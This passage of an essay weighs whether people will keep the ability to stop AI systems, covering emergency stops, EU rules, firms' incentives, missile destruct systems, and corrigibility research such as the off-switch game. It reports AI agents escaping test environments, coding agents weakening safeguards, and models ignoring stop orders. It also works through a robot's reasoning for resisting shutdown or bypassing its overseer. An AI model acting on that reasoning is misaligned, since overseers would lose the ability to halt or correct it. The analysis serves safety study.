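This is good evidence that a society can make its machines much safer, but weaker evidence that designers do so unprompted. Factory owners in 1900 presumably wanted to be able to stop their machines too, yet their workers died at rates that Pinker himself calls shocking. The improvement also came from counting accidents, which had to happen first. People can learn this way from thousands of separate crashes and crushed hands, but not from a failure so large that there is no second attempt.

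Testing is also harder than it was when Pinker wrote. Casper and Mindermann list behavior that undermines control as a major practical challenge for safety testing, and call for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being evaluated. "Don't build one" is sound advice, but it only works if everyone able to build the machine follows it.

### Many kinds of control

Narayanan and Kapoor put much less weight on a single stop than the designer argument does. They describe two extremes. At one, people leave safety decisions to the machine and rely on having trained it well. At the other, a person approves every action it takes, which they think usually ends with her as a rubber stamp or with the firm losing to a less careful competitor. They place their hopes in the methods between these extremes, many of them from older branches of engineering:

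- A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state by default.
- A circuit breaker halts a system automatically when some measurement passes a set limit.
- Under the rule of least privilege, a system has access only to what its task requires.
- Reversible actions let people undo what a system has done.
- Monitoring alerts a person when a system departs from its expected behavior, so she needn't watch it constantly.

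Some of these methods make premise 4 easier to satisfy. A circuit breaker doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time, because a person chose the limit in advance, but that person had to foresee what would need limiting. A reversible action gives people a second chance if they notice a problem late. In nuclear reactors, according to the essay, narrow automatic tools handle what people are too slow for, while people keep control of the system as a whole.

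Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. They compare this to industrialization, which turned much factory work from making things by hand into monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and responding to breakdowns. They also expect people to spend more time specifying what they want, which is already a surprisingly large part of outsourcing software development.

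Specifying what a system should do is a way of steering it, so if the prediction is right, people will do more than halt the machine, and the case for human control won't need premise 5. Their position is stronger than the designer argument in that respect, but it depends on a further claim, that AI systems won't be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. They concede that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine, and they predict that few real-world tasks are like this. If many are, a person employed to control AI may have little to contribute beyond formal approval.

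A job controlling AI doesn't guarantee control. The programmer in Doctorow's example has the job of reviewing AI-written code, but is given more than anyone could review.

### Stops that the law requires

The most familiar evidence for premise 3 is the red button on factory machines. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 requires most machines to have an emergency stop. The stop must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks, and it must work in every operating mode. Releasing the button must not restart the machine. The directive allows the button only as a backup to other safeguards, and it exempts machines on which a button wouldn't reduce the risk.

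Even on a simple machine, the designer has to decide how it should stop. The international standard IEC 60204-1 allows two kinds of emergency stop. One cuts the power immediately, and the other uses the power to brake the machine before cutting it off. A heavy saw blade may need the second kind, since it could keep spinning for some time without power. Engineers can make this choice well because they know how a blade behaves when the power goes off.

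The EU's AI Act extends the idea to software. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight, covers "high-risk" systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Providers must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

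Most of these requirements concern premise 4. The legislators evidently didn't assume that a person with a stop button would know when to press it, and they made providers partly responsible for ensuring that she can tell. Providers still have some discretion, because the duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate," and oversight measures must be built into the system itself only "when technically feasible."

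For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the article requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Unlike in the usual arrangement, the process waits for their approval, so it doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error in time. The double check can be waived for police, border and asylum work where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

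None of this binds anyone yet. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that the EU published in July postponed it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the rules for high-risk systems will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit, from 2 December 2027, and to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards companies needed to show compliance weren't ready. Companies can keep selling a type of system that was lawfully on the market before the deadline, as long as they don't materially change its design. AI in machinery will mostly follow the separate Machinery Regulation, to which the Commission must add suitable health and safety requirements.

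The AI Act is thus good evidence that European lawmakers want AI systems to have stops. It is weaker evidence about what makers want, because the lawmakers must have expected some makers to leave out stops or oversight tools unless required to include them.

The Singapore Consensus is closer to a statement by the industry. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including employees of leading AI companies, and its companion report on managing the risks of agents draws on developers' accounts of their own practice. The companion report lists interruptibility as one of ten basic principles. Yet the main report includes the ability to intervene while an agent is running among its research priorities, so its contributors don't consider the problem solved. Casper and Mindermann add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger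 incentives and accountability to adopt them. In those incidents, the step from premise 2 to premise 3 failed even though somebody knew how to build the safeguard.

### An emergency brake outside the model

Nadella's essay of 10 October 2026 contains one of the most direct endorsements of premise 2 by the head of a large technology company. He writes that someone with the right authority must be able to halt a model at any moment, even when it is partway through a job. He calls this an emergency brake and makes it part of one of his seven principles, which also include tamperproof records of what a model does and prompt disclosure when it fails.

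Nadella compares AI models to employees. Companies already give some people access to important systems, knowing that even honest insiders can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker. So they check identities, limit privileges and keep logs. Nadella wants them to treat AI models the same way, with the controls outside the model. He traces this to an idea from 1970s information security that is still accepted, that a program should not be able to tamper with whatever enforces its permissions.

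Suppose an agent is cleaning up a company's customer database and asks to delete 40,000 records. The request goes to an ordinary program, which checks it against a list of actions the agent may take. If an authorized person has pressed pause, the program refuses this request and every later one, whatever the agent writes in reply.

This is probably the best available answer to the problem that Samuel's reply left open. The agent's behavior is learned, but people can write the program that blocks it by hand, then read and test it. Samuel's claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in is close to true of that program. The company can know that the blocking program will work without understanding the model, as long as every action the model can take passes through the program and the program has no flaw that a capable model could exploit. Those conditions are hard to meet in a company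 with thousands of connected programs. The blocking program also can't restore records that the agent deleted before anyone paused it.

Nadella describes what companies should do. By his own account, they already give models sensitive data and let them take "mission-critical actions" without being able to explain the models' behavior, and more advanced models will need containment technology that the industry has yet to standardize. Microsoft also has a product to sell to companies that agree with him. His concern may still be sincere, and the product fits the claim that makers can profit from offering control. But the company that pays for that control decides who counts as an authorized person, and it may well exclude a warehouse worker whose pace the model sets.

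## When designers have reasons to leave out a stop

Even a careful designer who knows what a stop is for may decide to leave it out. Testing it may give a rival time to catch up, or the people who would get hurt without it may be strangers who can't hold her accountable. Others may trust her promise more if she can't take it back. An enemy might get hold of the switch. Each of these reasons counts against premise 2 of the designer argument, that designers want to be able to stop the system. Premise 1, that humans decide how to build it, faces a newer problem, because AI systems now do part of the building.

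### Two firms and one stop

Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who make the main commercial case for human control, accept that competition can reward companies for neglecting safety. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they give the recent example of TikTok, which put pressure on other social media companies to add more algorithmic recommendations to their feeds. The same pressure applies to any safeguard that slows a company down or costs it money, though these companies didn't remove a stop to go faster.

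Suppose two firms sell competing AI agents, and each earns 10. A working stop costs its owner 2, partly in engineering and partly in slower releases. A firm without a stop gets to market sooner and takes 4 from a rival that has one. It also bears expected accident losses of h, so a one-in-ten chance of losing 40 would make h equal to 4. One firm's earnings then depend on both firms' choices:

| | Rival keeps its stop | Rival leaves it out |
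|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its stop | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 2 − 4 = 4 |
| Firm leaves it out | 10 + 4 − h = 14 − h | 10 − h |

If the rival keeps its stop, the firm does better without one when 14 − h is more than 8, which means h is below 6. If the rival leaves its stop out, the firm does better without one when 10 − h is more than 4, which again means h is below 6. So when h is below 6, each firm does better without a stop, whatever the other does.

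Each firm then earns 10 − h. If h is above 2, that is less than the 8 each would have earned if both had kept their stops. With h at 4, each earns 6, and a firm that restored its stop alone would earn 4. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the managers of both firms sincerely want a stop and say so in public, their products won't have one.

Liability can lead firms to include a stop. Suppose a firm's accidents do expected harm of 9, of which the firm bears 4 and strangers bear 5. A law that makes the firm pay for all of it raises h from 4 to 9. Because 9 is above 6, each firm does better with a stop whatever its rival does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to have this effect.

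Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks competition can also push companies toward safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

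Suppose that, in the example, a good reputation brings a firm 3 in recruits and customers if it is the only one with a stop, and h stays at 4. The careful firm now earns 7, more than the 6 it would get by leaving the stop out. Its careless rival earns 10, more than the 8 it would get by adding one. The market therefore settles with one careful firm and one careless one, so a good reputation can keep a stop in some products without putting one in all of them.

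Amodei's evidence comes from his own company, and he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, whose lead also accelerates the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to that tradeoff in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), arguing that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to build superintelligence as well as the race to be safe, and that its idea of "the top" is still woefully inadequate.

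### When strangers bear the loss

If h is below 2, the firms in the example face no dilemma. With h at 1, each earns 9 without a stop and 8 with one, so they would reject even an enforceable agreement to keep their stops. Suppose strangers bear another 8 in expected harm from each firm's accidents. The two firms together then gain 2 by leaving out their stops, while strangers lose 16. Firms have a reason to ask for a common rule when rivalry is the only problem, but when most of the harm falls on other people, someone else has to demand the rule.

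Narayanan and Kapoor explain why firms could push so much of the cost onto others. It is hard for customers to judge how safe a product is, and for workers to judge how safe a workplace is. Expectations matter too. In the early decades of the automobile, people didn't consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, another company's platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face hadn't chosen the safeguards for the test and had no way to halt it. OpenAI could stop its own work, and it did. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. The missing safeguards were therefore containment and monitoring rather than a stop, but an outsider was still the first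 to be harmed. California has since sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments, and it wants a court to order safeguards. In the example's terms, the state is trying to raise h.

Courts can raise a firm's expected loss from an accident only so far, because a firm can't lose more than it has. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an accident that does 1,000 in damage. The expected harm is 10, which should be enough to make the firm keep its stop. But if the firm is worth only 200, the most it can expect to lose is 1 percent of 200, or 2. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention that a very large company might destroy civilization before it went out of business, which they see as a reason to prevent such concentrations of power. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants to keep liability for AI companies that fail to take reasonable care, but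 rejects the view that liability is enough by itself.

### Promises that nobody can take back

The power to stop can be a disadvantage even to the person who holds it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in his work on bargaining and deterrence that people can gain by giving up options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack. Giving up an option can also help someone make a promise. If a bank says it will never freeze an account but keeps a switch that would freeze it, the customer has to trust the bank, which she wouldn't have to do if there were no switch.

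Some designers of financial software have built on this idea. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Its designers can write it so that nobody, including themselves, can halt or change it later. People who put money into such a program don't need to trust the designers to leave it alone, but they do have to trust that the code has no serious flaw.

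Balancer, one of the oldest exchanges of this kind, compromised by letting its designers pause a new pool of deposits for a limited period, after which that power expired. Presumably they thought serious flaws would show up early. On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in pools from the exchange's second version and took more than $100 million across nine blockchain networks, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025).

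The attack was close to an experiment on the value of a stop, because only some pools could still be paused. According to Rekt News' *Balancer*, emergency controls triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later Balancer had frozen all the newer pools it could pause. The older pools stayed open while the attacker worked through them one by one. Balancer said many of them had been running for years and were outside the pause window, according to FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after $120 million Balancer hack* (2025).

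The designers may have been right to let the power expire. A dishonest employee, a thief or a court could use a permanent pause switch against depositors, some of whom may have chosen the exchange because it had no such switch. But the case is a clear counterexample to premise 2, because the designers wanted a stop for a while and then wanted not to have one.

### A stop that the enemy can use

Engineers have known for decades how to stop a missile in flight. During a test, a safety officer can blow it up by remote control if it goes off course. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, pointed out that American missiles with nuclear warheads had no remote destruct mechanism. Yet in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that if either launched a nuclear weapon by accident, it would make every effort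 to destroy the weapon or render it harmless.

The US military deliberately left out a mechanism for disabling nuclear weapons in flight. In *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, Allen and Levin (2024) quote General Thomas Power, an early head of the US Strategic Air Command, who feared that people with inside knowledge could use such a mechanism to "dud" the weapons. They also quote the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that the command worried the Soviets might find a way to detonate all the missiles in midflight.

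The fear of sabotage has some basis. An accidental launch would probably involve one missile or a few, while a stolen code might disable hundreds at once, and an enemy with the code might be more willing to attack. Schelling's point also applies, since an enemy might gamble that a president who could call missiles back would lose her nerve. But Power and Schlosser gave sabotage as the reason.

Frankel, a physicist, tried to show that engineers could keep an enemy from triggering a missile's self-destruct. He proposed that each missile carry a random 32-digit binary number and destroy itself if it received the same number by radio. A computer could quickly broadcast all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible numbers, so the missile would accept only a few attempts. Even if it allowed 100, an enemy's chance of guessing correctly would be about one in 43 million. The transmitter would need no more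 than 12 watts, and Frankel considered the electronics quite conventional.

Spies were a harder problem. Frankel suggested storing the numbers at separate sites, or splitting each one so that a thief would have to rob two or more places. He admitted that no general principle could reduce the risk of espionage to zero. He also quoted McGeorge Bundy, once national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, as saying that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk."

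The country in the missile's path would also have to believe that the missile had been stopped, or it might retaliate anyway. Frankel therefore rejected relying only on the cheapest method, a signal that quietly disarms the warhead. Someone could also fake a conventional explosion and leave the warhead intact. A very small nuclear explosion high above the earth would be the most convincing proof, because the other country could detect its X-rays. The rule that a stop must have a known and acceptable result usually concerns the people operating the system, but here the people who most need to know the result are its targets.

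John Allen, a retired general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, revived the proposal in 2024, urging the Pentagon to build an abort command into Sentinel, its $140 billion replacement for the old land-based missiles. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to reach Russia from the United States, and it can receive radio signals for most of that time. They argue that cryptography has improved enormously and that two generations of officials have grossly underestimated how well engineers can protect a missile from tampering. Their argument is strongest against an enemy who tries to guess or jam the signal, since better cryptography does less to stop an insider, whom Power had specifically worried about.

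Less dramatic machines pose the same problem on a smaller scale. If a clinic can switch off a patient's brain implant by radio, so can anyone who steals the clinic's access code. An attacker with an authorized manager's password could use Nadella's emergency brake to halt all of a company's agents during its busiest week. Designers can usually make such attacks difficult, and for most machines the stop is worth the risk. But a stop becomes more useful to an enemy as the system becomes more important to keep running.

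### Does caution or competition win?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny any of these incentives. They think caution usually outweighs them where mistakes are serious, because organizations are slow to hand important decisions to software they don't understand. As evidence, they cite a list of about 50 applications of software that predicts what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance. Most rely on statistical methods that are decades old and fairly easy to interpret.

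They also describe a less careful organization. The health software company Epic sold a tool for detecting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. They expect experiences like this to keep adoption slow. After the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added circuit breakers that halt trading.

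The AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are looking at the wrong organizations. Its paper *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace, rather than the most conservative. It points out that the website X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. X took Grok down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

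They also cite surveys in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Much of this happened without any institution deciding on it. For example, a hospital might spend months choosing a sepsis tool while its doctors consult a chatbot on their phones.

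These figures are good evidence against the claim that AI spreads slowly, but they show less about stops. A doctor who asks a chatbot whether she has missed anything can ignore its reply, and X was able to take Grok down. The surveys do undermine the idea that institutions will test a system thoroughly before anyone relies on it. Narayanan and Kapoor need that idea because, in their account, systems get important work by first doing less important work well.

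The two sides disagree less about competition than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets fail without regulation, and that regulation might come too late if adoption were very fast. They had not seen rapid adoption in consequential tasks. The AI Futures Project expects rapid adoption first inside AI companies, which face little regulation and are very good at using AI. So the disagreement is largely about whether regulators will have time to learn from an accident and act before a much worse one happens.

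Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more sharply with the AI Futures Project about countries. They think accidents mostly hurt the country that allowed them, so governments have little reason to race. They compare AI to nuclear power, which had no arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons. But they leave military AI out of their analysis. The AI Futures Project replies that military competition is central to arms races, and that the US military depends on the same companies that sell AI to civilians. This reply seems right, because the history of the missile destruct system suggests that armed forces have a stronger reason than any company to reject a stop. An argument that excludes them can't show that humanity as a whole will keep control.

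### When machines do some of the designing

So far the designers have been people with reputations to protect and lawsuits to fear, but that is becoming less true in AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks from staff without any human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

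Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise doesn't measure the agents' ability alone. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude counted as leading a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the estimate came from Claude.

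None of the usual reasons to include a stop applies directly to an agent, which won't lose customers, go bankrupt or be sued. The company using it might, but those threats affect the design only if people at the company turn them into instructions, training or tests. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to build a system for running experiments, with a command that halts everything. She tests the command on one experiment and it works. If the agent's code doesn't also halt the smaller jobs that each experiment launches, she may not find out until she needs to stop them. This can happen even if the agent has no wish to avoid being stopped, because her test was the only check on whether the command did what she wanted.

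Raising h therefore works less directly here. In the two-firm example, a higher h makes a manager want a stop, and the example assumes that the firm then has one that works. When machines do the design, the manager's wish has to be put into a specification and a check, and anything left out of both may be missing from the product. There is already some evidence of this problem. EconoTimes also mentions an October incident report in which OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behavior by AI.

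One could reply that people still approve the result. In September, OpenAI wrote that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents produced, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months needed at least one human intervention. In November, the company repeated that humans are "still central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Anthropic describes Claude diagnosing a broken data pipeline, repairing and testing it, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the repair.

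This is a good reply as long as the person can judge what she is approving. A researcher who planned an experiment can often see whether its result makes sense, and she can test a stop by pressing it, which is much easier than building one. Approval also gives her power, since nothing goes ahead without it.

Human checking becomes less thorough as the volume of work grows. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher each day in October. A researcher who spent an eight-hour day only checking would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work. Running time is a poor measure of how much there is to check, and agents can do some of the checking, but the researcher then needs a reason to trust those agents. Human judgment may not stay better than the agents' for long, either. Interviewed researchers criticized the agents' judgment and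 said people came up with the ideas they were asked about behind a recent model, GPT-6 Astra. But they also said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Amodei proposes a law that would give people more time to examine a new model before it helps design others. A model significantly more capable than its predecessors could not help improve future frontier models for a set period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen that period substantially. He wants to prevent what he calls "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon. He still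 opposes a pause in AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic will try a shorter version by itself. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei committing the company to 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier. Häggström thinks this is hopelessly short.

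The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 is about what the two-firm example would predict, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law makes them all wait. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had already warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. OpenAI is in a similar position. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that its chief scientist called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules while the company described how AI was speeding up its research. A firm that wanted the safer outcome but would fall behind by choosing it alone would act the same way, so this may not be hypocrisy.

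Even the longer wait might not delay superintelligence by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had hoped slowing down might gain a year or two. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the same group's model to estimate that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with high uncertainty. He welcomes the proposal but wants a longer wait, and he would prefer to pause AI research and negotiate an international slowdown with China.

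Both estimates depend on one group's model, but OpenAI's records show the same kind of substitution. In August 2026 the company restricted its strongest model, Astra, to more secure computers. Over the following week, the computing power it gave to models of that class fell by 59 percent in the workloads it analyzed. Its researchers offset about 85 percent of the drop by moving capacity to other models.

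## Whether the machine will let itself be stopped

A maker can pay for a stop, test it, and still find that it doesn't work when someone needs it. An elevator's brake works partly because the elevator doesn't take the brake into account. A machine that predicts the results of its actions and picks the action with the best predicted result can include its own stop in those predictions, just as it includes traffic or the weather. For such a machine, premise 3 of the designer argument, that designers who want a stop will build one that works, depends on what the machine does about the stop.

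### How a goal gives a machine reason to stay on

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro has argued for years that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to avoid being switched off. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) reduces the argument to the example of a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play when it is off. Omohundro writes that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this argument, though people at his lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

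Suppose the robot's program scores each possible future by the number of games the robot wins and picks the action with the highest expected score. If the robot stays on, its expected score is 100. There is a 30 percent chance that its owner will unplug it tonight, and then it will win no more games. If it does nothing about this, its expected score is 0.7 × 100 = 70. If it gives up the time for one game to lock the door to the room with the socket, its expected score is 99, so it locks the door.

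Nothing in this calculation refers to survival. If the robot could be unplugged without missing any games, it would leave the door open. The argument needs only a score that people wrote and a machine that is good at raising it, so Samuel's reply to Wiener, that a machine has no will of its own, doesn't answer it. An earlier post on Omohundro's website, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), argues that a score that counts only chess gives no negative weight to murder, so a robot that expected the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it would have a reason to kill him.

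A goal alone isn't enough to make a machine resist being stopped, though. The chess program on a phone also picks its moves by score, but it chooses only among chess moves. In *Corrigibility*, a paper on machines that accept correction, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out that it is easy to make a simple program shut down when someone presses a button. The difficulty arises when a machine's options include disabling the shutdown code, talking its programmers out of pressing the button, or building a second machine without a button. The goal must also extend past the moment of stopping. If a robot's only goal is to win tonight's game, unplugging it afterward doesn't interfere with that goal.

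Soares and his coauthors apply the same reasoning to changes of goal, so a machine may resist being redirected as well as being stopped. A machine that maximizes chess wins will win fewer games if someone reprograms it to play checkers, so it has a reason to resist the change, even if it knows that its programmers meant it to play checkers all along.

Today's AI models are trained and don't contain a written score for every possible future, so Omohundro's argument is a reason to check how they behave, but it doesn't predict what they will do. In tests, most models have complied with instructions to stop, but some have not always done so.

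### The off-switch game

If a machine's goal gives it a reason to stay on, one remedy is to give it a different kind of goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. Stuart Russell, a co-author, had summed up Omohundro's point by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. But a robot that fetches coffee for someone's benefit has less reason to fetch it if she objects, because her objection is evidence that she doesn't want it.

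In the game, the robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0 to her, and the action is worth an amount that she can judge but the robot can only estimate.

Say the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and she judges wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The robot's options then have these values:

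| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let her decide | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e* |

Letting her decide is better than acting when 6 − 10*e* is more than 2, that is, when *e* is below 0.4. If she never makes a mistake, deferring to her is worth 6, three times as much as acting, because she allows every good action and blocks every bad one. If she decides by tossing a coin, her decision carries no information about whether the action is good. In that case *e* is 0.5 and deferring is worth only 1, so the robot does better to bypass her.

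Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved the general version for a person who always judges correctly. Deferring to her is never worse than the other two options, however confident the robot is, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. They compare this to the standard result in decision theory that free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

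### What happens when the machine grows confident

Suppose the robot learns more about her and now puts the probability that the action is good at 0.95. Acting at once is worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, and letting her decide is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so the robot defers only if her error rate *e* is below 0.05. Her judgment and the switch haven't changed, but the error rate at which the robot stops deferring to her has fallen from 40 percent to 5 percent.

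With these payoffs, both figures follow from one rule. If *p*, the probability that the action is good, is at least one half, the robot defers while *e* is below 1 − *p*, which is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. So it lets her decide as long as it estimates that she makes fewer mistakes than it does.

Sometimes we'd want a machine not to let itself be stopped. Hadfield-Menell's group gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. If a person errs one time in ten and the robot's 95 percent confidence is justified, acting at once is worth 9 to her and waiting for her decision is worth 8.5, so she is slightly better off without the switch.

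But suppose the robot is wrong about how much it knows, and actions like this one are really good only 60 percent of the time. It still acts at once, because its calculation hasn't changed. She gets an average of 2, but would have got 5 by deciding for herself. The robot can't tell this case from the one where its estimate is right. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow might have reported high confidence too. People want to be able to stop a machine mostly when it is confidently mistaken, and that is when this kind of machine is least likely to leave the decision to them.

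The size of the possible harm can offset some of this. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, a robot that is 95 percent confident gets 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 from acting and 9.5 − 14.5*e* from deferring. It therefore defers while *e* is below about 0.34. Even a confident machine can have good reason to wait before doing something drastic, if it recognizes how bad the result could be.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine excessively uncertain. Hadfield-Menell's group found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants has a stronger incentive to defer but produces less value for its owner, and that the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from. A company competing for customers would be tempted to sell the more confident version.

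### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that the machine already aims at the person's good. The game shows how a machine with that aim would treat its off switch, but not how to build such a machine.

The game also has no penalty for waiting. When the robot is 95 percent confident, even a person who never errs improves the result by only half a point, from 9 to 9.5. If the penalty for waiting were larger than that, the robot would act without her. The game also has only one decision, and her switch is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell's group warns that if a robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then decide for itself.

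*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the game so that chance first picks the value of the action, which makes explicit another assumption, that both players know the probabilities. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the setting somewhat more realistic. The person signals her preference, and the robot uses a machine-learning model to estimate from the signal what she wants. If she is fully rational, the robot never disables its switch, as in the earlier result. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. Uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will, much as in the worked example, where a robot with 60 percent confidence still bypasses a person who errs half the time. This version also assumes that the person and the robot start with the same probabilities, which is unlikely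 in practice.

The machine also has to be uncertain about the right thing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares worked, to the program that Russell leads at Berkeley. It imagines an AI that sets out to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only which color that is. The AI might well ask people about colors, but it wouldn't treat their horror at the paperclips as information. *Corrigibility* (2015) gives a similar example of a machine that aims to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

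The designers of these machines left the truth out of the possibilities the machine considers, but including it would be difficult. They would have to make the machine take seriously the possibility that its whole account of what people want is mistaken, in ways the designers themselves haven't thought of. Even a machine that does this will eventually have learned whatever people can teach it, and then it gains nothing from waiting for them, even if its conclusions are wrong.

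### Making the machine indifferent

Another approach is to design the machine to be indifferent to being stopped, as Tim Tyler proposes in his talk *Stopping Superintelligence*. He agrees with Omohundro that a powerful goal-seeking machine will by default resist being turned off, because it usually can't make progress toward its goal once it is off. But he thinks designers can remove this resistance by choosing the goal carefully.

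He reports a concern about this that Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. A machine that is supposed to switch itself off might be slightly uncertain whether it should, and that could be enough to keep it running if switching off by mistake would mean a large loss. For example, if the loss would be 1,000,000 and the machine puts the chance of a mistake at one in a thousand, switching off has an expected loss of 1,000.

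Tyler calls this analysis sloppy. He says that a well-built machine won't act on a doubt without good evidence, and that the loss is large only because someone let the value of being off fall far below the value of running. Designers control both. They can always keep the value of being off equal to the expected value of running, so that the machine loses nothing from a mistaken shutdown.

Soares and colleagues worked out what happens when designers do this. They wanted a machine that meets five requirements:

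- It shuts down when someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent the press.
- It has no incentive to cause the press.
- It builds other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- In all other respects it does its normal job.

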